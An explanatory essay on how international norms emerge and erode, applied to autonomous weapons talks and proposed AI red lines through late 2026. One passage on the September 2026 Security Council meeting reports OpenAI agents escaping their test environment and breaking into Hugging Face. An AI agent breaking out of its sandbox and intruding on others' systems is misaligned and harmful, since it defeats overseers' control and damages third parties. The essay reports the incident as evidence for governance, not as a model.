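# How international norms against harmful AI uses could emerge, spread or erode

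## What an international norm is and how to tell whether one exists

An international norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour that states or other international actors share and feel they ought to follow. Two examples are that armies should spare medical staff and that governments should let women vote. Treaties record some norms, but others are unwritten. Political scientists began to study norms closely in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Most were constructivists, scholars who hold that shared ideas shape what states do, alongside money and weapons. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gave the definition that most of them now use, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", and the best-known account of how a norm spreads. It had been cited more than 7,900 times by the time Jurkovich published *What Isn't a Norm*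 in 2019.

### Norms, laws, pledges and habits

Jurkovich breaks the definition of a norm into parts that can be checked. A norm specifies an actor (the "given identity"), an action and an obligation. A community must share all three, in terms specific enough that its members could identify a violator. An idea that lacks any of these parts is not a norm, and campaigners will find it much harder to use it to shame anyone.

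If a behaviour is common but not obligatory, it is a regularity rather than a norm. Jurkovich gives the example of American adults drinking coffee in the morning, which everyone expects, though nobody shames a person who skips it. Among states, such a regularity is easy to mistake for restraint. A state that has never used a weapon may not have it, or may have had no reason to use it, so we can infer little from its record about what its leaders think is right.

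A norm must specify who has to act. Without that, it is only a moral principle. Most people agree that nobody should go hungry, but they do not agree on who must provide the food, so hunger saddens them without their blaming anyone in particular. Jurkovich classes "sustainable development" as a principle too, which would explain why other scholars found that it failed to change behaviour as norms are supposed to. Negotiators often like principles because, as Finnemore points out in a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, a principle lets governments stay vague about who has to do what.

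A law can name the actor, the action and the duty and still not be a norm, because a law exists whether or not anyone believes in it. The United States has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll that Jurkovich cites, 63 percent of American respondents called torture "often" or "sometimes" justified and only 15 percent said never. The poll is evidence about a norm among the American public, not among governments, so claims that a norm exists should specify who is supposed to hold it. Norms can also exist without laws. Finnemore notes that engineers have strong shared views about what makes good software, hardly any of which have legal force. Campaigners still usually want a law, because it specifies who should do what and, within a country, lets courts enforce the expectation.

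Voluntary commitments cause the most confusion, partly because diplomats call them norms. According to a 2022 paper from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), the word has a slightly different meaning in UN cybersecurity talks, where it refers to voluntary rules. Signing such a rule shows that a government was willing to sign, but how others react when someone ignores the rule shows whether they share an expectation that it be followed. In April 2017, forty-one donors pledged six billion dollars in aid for Syria, and Jurkovich doubts that any state that failed to pay would have suffered for it. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. A declaration by one government is even weaker evidence of a norm. American officials had long argued against hacking foreign firms for commercial gain, but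 according to Finnemore, a norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

Norms vary in strength and can be regional, so an accurate answer to whether one exists is often qualified, such as "a weak one, in Europe". Norms also need not be good, since slavery rested on norms that slaveholders and many others thought proper.

### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's development into emergence, cascade and internalisation. They argue that each stage involves different actors, motives and methods.

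To emerge, a norm needs norm entrepreneurs, the people, organisations or states that try to persuade others to accept a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to give up the established view that captured medics and supplies were spoils of war. A new norm always competes with an existing one in this way, and entrepreneurs challenge the old norm by framing, which means renaming and dramatising a practice until people see it differently. Some deliberately break the old standard, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain entrepreneurs' motives without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea,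 though they add that many are pursuing their own interests as they have come to redefine them. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, either a group founded for the cause or a standing body such as the World Bank, whose staff and agenda then influence the norm.

In most cases, states write an emerging norm into the rules of some organisation before it spreads widely. These rules define what counts as a violation and how governments will coordinate their response. The norm reaches a tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it, which Finnemore and Sikkink estimate rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted it.

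During the cascade that follows, governments adopt the norm even where no domestic movement demands it. This happens through socialisation, in which states that already follow the norm, international organisations and campaign networks praise governments that join and criticise those that stay out, sometimes adding sanctions or aid. Governments respond because they want legitimacy, partly since their own citizens judge them by what other countries say about them. They also want to show that they belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that the evidence for this last motive, esteem, comes from experiments with individuals and is difficult to extend to states.

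Internalisation is the stage at which people stop debating the norm and follow it almost automatically. Professions and bureaucracies instil it through training, which teaches soldiers, doctors and lawyers what to value, and through repetition, which turns compliance into habit. A fully internalised norm is powerful, since people need little motive to follow it, but the lack of debate makes it hard to see.

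Finnemore and Sikkink support their example of women's suffrage with a 1997 statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848 and launched an international association in 1904. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, so the norm took over eighty years to emerge. About forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but later countries acted without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first, and the great powers Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years after them.

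How sharp the acceleration looks depends on the starting year. From 1848 to 1930, about one state adopted women's suffrage every four years, and the pace afterwards was about ten times as fast. If the count starts in 1890, roughly when national governments began to act, the later pace is only about five times the earlier one. The cascade was probably also uneven. Krook and True (2010), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, report that when the United Nations began in 1945, only slightly more than half of its 51 members gave women equal voting rights or let them hold public office. The two counts cover different sets of states, but the UN figure suggests that many of the forty-eight adopted suffrage after the Second World War. The change in who was pushing for suffrage is better evidence of a tipping point than the change in speed.

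### A checklist for recognising a norm

Nobody can observe a norm directly, just as nobody can directly observe an interest or a threat. But Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a sense of obligation makes people explain their actions, and these explanations leave a record. Their test, with some additions, consists of three questions.

1. Do those who engage in the conduct justify it, or hide it? In the 1990s the United States explained at length why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in Korea. Had there been no emerging norm against mines, American officials would have had nothing to explain. Concealment points the same way, but more weakly, because governments also keep operations secret simply to make them work. A government that is caught and denies the act, when it could have defended it, gives better evidence.
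2. Do others object when it happens? Criticism, loss of reputation and sanctions all count. Objections from third parties deserve more weight than those of the victim or a rival, who would complain anyway.
3. Does behaviour change? The actors to watch are those that had the means and a reason to carry on. This question measures what a norm does, and one should record the answer apart from the other two.

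Jurkovich argues that a social response to violation is necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm, and that verbal justification is neither, because people also explain generous acts that nobody required of them. For example, a woman who sponsors a child abroad might say it seemed like a good thing to do, and a researcher who codes statements for moral language would wrongly record a norm of charity.

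That is a good reason to distrust governments when they justify following a supposed standard. It applies less to the landmine case, where the United States was excusing a departure from one. Jurkovich borrows the philosopher J. O. Urmson's example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. A soldier who doesn't do this owes nobody an explanation. So an excuse is fair evidence of an obligation, unlike self-praise. Relying on objections alone is also a problem, because people can object only to what they know about. When violations are easy to hide, a lack of objections may mean that no one has noticed them.

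### Why strength and compliance need separate measures

Finnemore and Sikkink don't use behaviour to test whether a norm exists, because scholars want to know whether norms change what states do. If scholars inferred the norm from the behaviour, they would be assuming the answer, and every well-behaved state would count as proof that the norm works.

The strength of a norm can also differ from the level of compliance with it. Suppose governments often break a rule, but each time they deny it and the rest of the world condemns them. The norm is strong but compliance is poor, and the remedy probably lies in detection and penalties. Now suppose that no government engages in some conduct, but none has ever called it wrong. Someone who tracked only behaviour would rate this second situation as safer because compliance looks perfect, even though it may vanish as soon as the conduct becomes useful.

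Scholars have not agreed on how to measure a norm's strength. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon, in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021), use how far states agree with the idea and how far international institutions have adopted it, but not compliance. By their measure, legal accountability for abuses after dictatorships and wars became a norm in the early 1990s and is now a strong one, while truth-seeking became a norm later and remains weak. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, as summarised in Dal Mastio and Panizza's *Norms* (2026), judge robustness by four indicators: acceptance in treaties and debate, third-party reactions to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions. Jo and Simmons, in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019), also count actions, and look beyond governments to ordinary publics. Lesch and Zimmermann's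 review of the field, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), finds that assessments of robustness vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions. When two experts disagree about whether a norm is dying, one may have counted violations and the other condemnations.

### Criticisms of the life cycle

Critics say the life cycle model is too linear. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that it includes norm entrepreneurs only at the start, does not allow for states as entrepreneurs, and leaves out domestic politics once an international institution has adopted the norm. They point to 2013, when the British Parliament voted down a motion supporting military action over Syria's use of chemical weapons, long after the norm against such weapons was established.

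Part of this is overstated. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that completing the cycle is not inevitable and that many norms never reach a tipping point. They also described entrepreneurs who kept working well after the tipping point, such as the Red Cross, which taught soldiers the rules of war and publicised breaches. But they did not explain how norms erode, and states do retreat from norms they once seemed to take for granted, the usual example being the norm against torture.

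A deeper objection is that Finnemore and Sikkink follow the spread of a norm as if everyone were adopting the same thing, which Orchard and Wiener call a "stability assumption". Krook and True argue that the dispute over what women's suffrage required had barely started at the point where the life-cycle view treats the norm as complete. In 1952 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on women's political rights by 46 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and more than forty states reserved the right not to apply some of it. At that time "participation" meant voting and standing for office. By the 1975 world conference in Mexico City, delegates were complaining that few women held leading positions, and in 1995 all 189 member states agreed in Beijing to a platform with a target of 30 percent. More than 100 countries have since adopted quotas for female candidates or set up state offices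 for women, though most quota policies brought mild increases or none.

They go further and claim that norms spread *because* they are vague, since each government can read its own meaning into the text. This is in tension with Jurkovich's requirement that a community be able to name a violator. Both may be right about different things, since vague wording makes governments more willing to sign, but accusing a violator requires specific wording. A campaign that wants both signatures and the ability to accuse violators has to decide when to make the wording specific.

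Antje Wiener argues that norms have a "dual quality". They structure behaviour, but people also remake them each time they apply them, so a norm can be stable for a while but is never fixed. On this view, a dispute does not by itself show that a norm is failing, and an observer has to ask what kind of dispute it is. Orchard and Wiener distinguish three kinds: objections to a violation or to complying at all, constructive argument over what a norm should require, and cases where someone has simply understood the norm differently. In 2008 the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed using the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine about protecting populations, to deliver cyclone aid to Myanmar without its government's consent. Others widely rejected this reading, and the UN's adviser on the doctrine called it a misapplication, but nobody attacked the doctrine itself. Stimmer and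 Bower, who study the American debate over "enhanced interrogation" in *A Rhetorical Approach to Norm Change* (2025), stress that speakers cannot impose a new meaning on their own.

Finnemore has since accepted much of this. The 2017 paper describes the meanings of norms as "dynamic" and refined by every new application. Jurkovich argues against taking the point too far, because if scholars call something a norm while its supporters are still arguing over who must do what, they will end up comparing successful norms with mere proposals.

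The third complaint is that the evidence comes mainly from successes. Finnemore and Sikkink drew mostly on women's rights and the laws of war, where campaigners eventually won a great deal. They do mention one failure, the temperance movement, which many of the same people organised and which never reached a tipping point. But a handful of successes cannot show how often a norm with twenty supporters goes on to win sixty, and Finnemore wrote in 2017 that failure may be the dominant outcome. The field has begun to correct for this. *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations* (Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener, 2025) has a chapter on failed norm emergence and a section on norm robustness. For now, the life cycle is a good guide to what has to happen for a norm to spread, but it can't reliably be used to estimate how likely that is.

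Some norms may also form without a campaign. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe work by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on how militaries shape what counts as appropriate by developing, testing and deploying autonomous weapons, with little public debate. Finnemore also allows for this route and traces some of the internet's engineering norms to repeated use. Practice is therefore worth watching as closely as speeches. Evidence of a change in norms can also depend on whom one asks. In *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025) note that most outside observers see marked changes in how UN peacekeepers work and in the rules they follow, while the peacekeepers themselves often report continuity.

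### Two AI practices

AI-enabled manipulation means using AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour by deceiving them, concealing things from them or exploiting their weaknesses. Examples include a government using AI to fill social media with fake citizens, or a company designing a chatbot to exploit a lonely user's attachment so that the user keeps paying. The definition excludes open persuasion, such as an honest campaign speech that a candidate delivers under their own name, even if AI drafted it. It doesn't specify who is doing the manipulating, so a norm would have to settle whether it binds states, companies or both.

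A dangerous release practice is making an AI system available, or running it with access to the outside world, without safeguards suited to the harm it could do. Examples include selling access to a model capable of serious cyberattacks without any check on its use, and running an unreliable agent on live websites during a test. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case because their release is practically irreversible. Publishing the weights is a violation only if the safeguards do not match the possible harm. Until governments and developers share some way of judging this, they will struggle to agree on who is violating the norm.

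## Choosing the conduct to forbid and wording the rule

Anyone who wants a new norm has to decide exactly what it forbids, and most topics are too broad for a single norm. Finnemore and Sikkink warn that political scientists tend to discuss slavery as if it were one norm, when it was a collection of norms that changed over time. "Military AI" and "AI manipulation" also cover many norms each. A campaign has to pick one and word it so that people can repeat it. Finnemore and Sikkink quote the political scientist James Fearon's general form for a norm, "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C".

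### Features that help a prohibition

Finnemore and Sikkink report that scholars think norms catch on more easily when they are clear and specific, and when they make universal claims rather than appeal to one culture or faith. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's study of campaign networks, adds that campaigns work best against bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short chain of causes links the injury to someone responsible. A prisoner burned by a known jailer fits this description. A family's hunger is harder to campaign against if it began when a lender's terms led a ministry to cut its budget, because the blame could fall on several parties. A new norm also catches on more easily if it fits one that people already accept. Campaigners against landmines, for example, could appeal to the old rule that soldiers must not attack civilians.

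The list is plausible, but some cases don't fit it. Handguns and rifles injure people through a very short causal chain, yet no treaty bans them. A 1936 protocol forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were in a place of safety. This rule was unusually specific for the laws of war, but Germany abandoned it early in the Second World War, and Britain and the United States later did much the same. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro compared it with the rules on bombing and gas and concluded that each military's established ways of fighting explained countries' conduct better than the quality of the norm did.

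### Price's objection

Richard Price argues in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that remain legal, which challenges the usual explanation that they are banned because they are uniquely horrible. In the First World War, about 2 percent of American gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter of those hit by bullets and shells, and defenders of gas argued in the 1920s that it was the more humane weapon. High explosive and fire also maim, suffocate and kill civilians. If cruelty alone produced bans, states should have banned several other weapons first.

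In Price's own historical explanation, the prohibition itself helped create the horror of gas weapons. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 renounced gas shells before anyone had an arsenal of them to defend. An older revulsion against poison lent the rule support, and later politicians treated gas as a separate category because their predecessors had.

This seriously weakens the feature list as a way of predicting which bans will succeed, because a scholar who already knows that a ban succeeded can nearly always describe the harm as vivid and the rule as clear. But much of the list is still useful as advice. The case for fitting a ban to existing norms is now stronger, since the link to poison is central to Price's own account. Clarity still matters too, because campaigners can choose how a rule is worded. Bodily harm and short causal chains make a case easier to present, but somebody still has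 to persuade others that this harm differs from the ones they tolerate.

### Who decides which causes get a hearing

A few large organisations often decide which problems become campaigns. Charli Carpenter, in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), used interviews and focus groups with practitioners to study why some problems never do. Smaller groups and lone experts bring far more causes than the field can take up, and they look to well-connected organisations such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for a signal about which ones are serious. In what Carpenter calls agenda vetting, staff at these organisations ask whether a problem fits their mandate, whether there is evidence and a workable remedy, who is bringing it to them, and whether another organisation already leads on the subject. An issue that falls between two fields can fail because organisations in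 each field consider it the other's responsibility.

Carpenter's cases include the campaign against circumcising infant boys. Activists could point to bodily harm, victims who cannot consent and a very short causal chain, yet the main human rights organisations declined to take it up. The campaign against autonomous weapons did win major support. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was warning about them publicly by 2007, and in 2009 he and three other academics founded a committee to press for limits. Many practitioners thought the subject sounded like science fiction. Then, in November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. A coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, followed in April 2013, and governments held their first UN meeting on the subject in May 2014.

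The sequence fits Carpenter's argument but can't prove it. Armed drones had become a public controversy in those same years, and organisations that want to win may choose causes that are already gaining support. Still, autonomous weapons would have ranked low on the feature list in 2012, when they had no known victims.

### What exactly to forbid

A rule can ban the use, possession, development or transfer of a technology. A ban on use restricts governments the least, because they can keep a stockpile as insurance, and violations tend to leave victims and witnesses. But governments that keep a stockpile may be tempted to use it. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of gas reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A ban on possession removes that temptation but requires inspections of stores and factories, including civilian ones.

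A ban on development applies earliest, before armies and firms have a stake in the technology, but it is also the hardest to check because research on an attack can look like research on a defence. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids development and stockpiling but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. A ban on transfer is easier to police because it targets a few suppliers, but countries without the weapon may resent a rule that lets its owners keep it. These categories overlap for software. A company that publishes a model's weights has transferred the model to everyone at once, so a rule about use would then have to reach everyone with a copy.

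A rule can forbid an act or an effect. If it forbids an act, an accuser need only show that somebody did it, but the rule will catch some harmless cases and miss new ways of doing the same damage. A rule against an effect covers any method, but the accuser must prove the damage, its cause and its size. A 1977 convention on altering the environment as a weapon covers techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Its negotiators had to attach an explanation that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. An effect-based rule on AI manipulation would be even harder to apply, because someone would have to show that messages changed people's minds. A rule against running networks of fake people would not need that proof.

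When negotiators define the forbidden act by its purpose, a single adverb can change what the rule covers. A 1996 protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near. Campaigners feared that governments would claim their mines had some other main purpose, and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines left out "primarily".

**A bright line or a standard of care.** The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises the question of how much, where and against whom. This is the main argument for bright lines and the reason appeals such as the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines ask for them. But bright lines become outdated. For example, a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model becomes less informative as developers learn to get more capability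 from the same amount of computing power.

A standard such as "reasonable safeguards" can keep up with the technology, but at first each actor judges its own conduct. Sweijs and Romansky report in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Centre for International Governance Innovation, 2024) that critics faulted both an American declaration and an international summit's call to action on military AI for not defining "responsible". Standards work better where courts or a profession can work out over time what they require, and international politics has few bodies that do this.

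A text can combine a flat prohibition with a restriction. Before the last round of expert talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting systems that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Soldiers would then not have to judge case by case whether a machine can recognise a surrendering person, because no machine would be selecting people as targets.

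### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. Sweden had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, the ICRC convened experts between 1989 and 1991, and Human Rights Watch exposed American programmes in 1995. A Chinese firm was already advertising such a weapon for sale. The United States had resisted a ban but reversed its policy in September 1995. The next month, before any army had used the lasers widely, states adopted a ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons.

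Opponents had raised essentially the same objection as Price, that it seems odd to forbid blinding a soldier whom one may lawfully kill. Supporters answered that blindness is permanent and severely disabling, that armies would have to care for large numbers of blinded veterans, and that the laws of war already forbade unnecessary suffering. The governments that mattered came to think they would be better off without the weapon, so the philosophical argument never had to be settled.

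The drafting made this easier. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions, but it does not forbid their development or possession. It allows range-finders and target designators and excludes blindness that results incidentally from their legitimate use, though it requires feasible precautions against it. It defines blindness as irreversible loss of sight that leaves vision below 20/200 in both eyes. Armies therefore gave up a narrow class of weapons and kept the lasers they relied on. However, the ban does not cover a weapon whose makers say it only dazzles, however close it comes to the threshold for blindness.

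### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons began under the same convention, which makes decisions by consensus. Informal meetings started in 2014. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but little else for years. The same consensus rule applied in 1995, so it alone cannot explain the different outcome, although relations between the great powers were also much better then.

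In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that campaigners against autonomous weapons have struggled partly because they copied the strategy behind the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Those bans covered objects that an inspector can photograph, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many existing weapons through software, so there is no single device to stigmatise. Some air defences have long been able to fire at incoming missiles without a human decision, and few governments wanted to outlaw them.

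In 2013 the British group Article 36 proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over attacks, which moved attention from the machine to the person. The phrase attracted wide support, partly because governments could interpret it in different ways. It might mean that a person approves each strike, that a commander limits the area and duration of an attack, or only that engineers tested the system properly. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". By September 2025 the draft text combined the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegations were still debating what that meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

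Rosert and Sauer also advise campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because better sensors might make it untrue. They would instead stress human dignity, arguing that it is wrong to leave a decision to kill to an algorithm, however accurate it is. Better technology would not weaken this argument. But a sceptic can object that killing someone with a landmine or an artillery shell is no more respectful of their dignity, and ask why using software is worse.

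Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones, so engineers have built drones that keep following a target after the link fails. Usually a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, and it may need only a software change to pick targets itself. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) describes growing alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones that strike independently have appeared only in select instances and have not been widely rolled out. It is probably too late to forbid these weapons before first use, as states did with blinding lasers, but not yet too late to act before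 they become common.

The CCW expert group had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This let states discuss wording without conceding that they wanted a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, delegations stressed the need for strong rules to uphold human control when they went through the draft again in March 2026. On 4 September, they adopted a final report that included a definition.

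Negotiators reworded the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems to reach consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The final report has "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". To qualify, the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with resulting loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. The Dutch chair said the new phrase meant the same and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

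The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the old wording, a component seemed to count as part of a weapon only if the weapon could not work without it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. The wording "operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Sari adds that because the test is what a system is capable of, sensors that merely could feed into an attack may count too, and might then need the legal review that states must give new weapons. The looser wording won consensus, as Krook and True would expect, but it will make violators harder to name.

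Opinions of the report differed, even among supporters of a treaty. The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiating. Campaigners quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

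The convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed launching negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Reuters also put the number at around 100. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

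*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, gives the most detailed account of the talks, though a partisan one. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be legally binding. ABC News reports that the talks will run for two more years.

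The meeting's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse". States had agreed on a definition in September but still could not agree in November to negotiate. So by 2026 disagreement over wording was no longer the main obstacle. The main obstacle was probably the interest of major arms producers in keeping their freedom. The earlier disputes over wording may still have done harm, because they took up years in which armies had less to give up. It is hard to tell how many of those disputes were sincere, since a government that wants no rule has good reason to keep asking for a better definition.

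### Questions to put to a proposed AI rule

According to Sweijs and Romansky, a norm is more likely to spread if key actors can accept it, others can check compliance, and someone can enforce it. The cases above suggest more specific questions.

1. Who must refrain from what, and could an outsider name a violator from the text alone?
2. At which stage does the rule apply (development, possession, transfer or use), and does a breach at that stage leave evidence?
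3. Must an accuser prove harm, or only that the act took place?
4. Which legitimate products or practices does the definition catch, and who will defend them?
5. Which accepted norm does the rule extend, and what is the answer when someone asks why this harm is worse than those that remain legal?
6. Who already depends on the conduct, and how many more will by the time talks end?
7. Will the line still separate the same cases after a software update, or after systems become more accurate?

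## Who could promote norms on AI, and who opposes them

Once campaigners have a clear rule, someone has to promote it. Promoters, known as norm entrepreneurs, need to convince listeners that they understand the subject and aren't simply hoping to profit from the rule. Besides this credibility, they need a platform, access to people who can change policy, and the persistence to campaign for a long time, since even the narrow ban on blinding lasers took Sweden and the Red Cross years. Hardly anyone has all four, so campaigns usually combine several kinds of promoter.

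Promoters of AI norms already have governments' attention, and their harder task now is to get agreement on something specific. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

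### Scientists and campaign groups

Scientists are well placed to explain what AI systems can do. The most prominent scientist promoting norms on AI is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, and has briefed the Security Council, which few campaigners get to do. But knowing how a system behaves doesn't settle what governments should forbid, and opponents will treat scientists as advocates once they argue for a particular law.

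Scientists have also struggled to turn warnings into restraint. In March 2023 Bengio, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking labs to pause work on the most advanced models for six months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* links the letter to fears that AI systems would start building better versions of themselves. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

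Campaigners made a broader appeal in September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its organisers were CeSIA (a French AI safety centre), The Future Society (a policy non-profit) and CHAI (a research centre at Berkeley). The appeal calls on governments to agree on red lines, meaning specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It set the end of 2026 as the deadline for having them in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

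More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban, signed, as did senior Chinese academics such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and individual staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of AI models, signed as a company, which none of the large American labs did.

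Most of the politicians at the head of the list have left office, so they bring prestige but can't commit a government. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, two of the organisations whose approval Carpenter found important, are not among the signatory organisations. The call also endorses no particular red line. It offers examples, such as bans on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, on hidden manipulation of children and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The physicist Anthony Aguirre told a side event that the call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. That is true of the idea of having red lines, but the signatures are weak evidence of support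 for any particular one.

The organisers also overstate how much governments have already accepted. They cite a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. But that text is a non-binding recommendation, and several governments that adopted it run large surveillance programmes at home.

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. By 5 December 2026 they had announced no agreement of this kind, and those most in favour were planning for 2027. Fifteen months was very short, given that the campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013 and has still not produced a treaty. The deadline may have helped convey urgency, but the organisers now need a new target, preferably one tied to a named rule.

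Other groups have proposed different limits. Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns for human rights online, lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and AI systems built to manipulate or exploit people. Only some of these are among the examples in the Global Call. Campaign groups agree that there should be limits, but unlike the campaigners against blinding lasers, they have not yet united behind a single one.

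### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

As president of the UN Security Council in September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. French officials argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. Recent accidents strengthened their case. In July, agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

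The table draws mainly on accounts of the meeting in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, scientist | Wants a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, licences for the most advanced AI and agreements promoting systems that are safe by design |
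| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Wants common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wants narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, plus common tests, verification and notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Wants companies to disclose full records of what their agents did, and wider use of open-source AI |
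| France (Jean-Noël Barrot) | Wants international regulation, as with atomic energy |
| Britain (Ed Miliband) | Wants a single set of global safety standards |
| United States (Michael Kratsios) | Opposes a pause or any new global structure, but favours sharing best practices |
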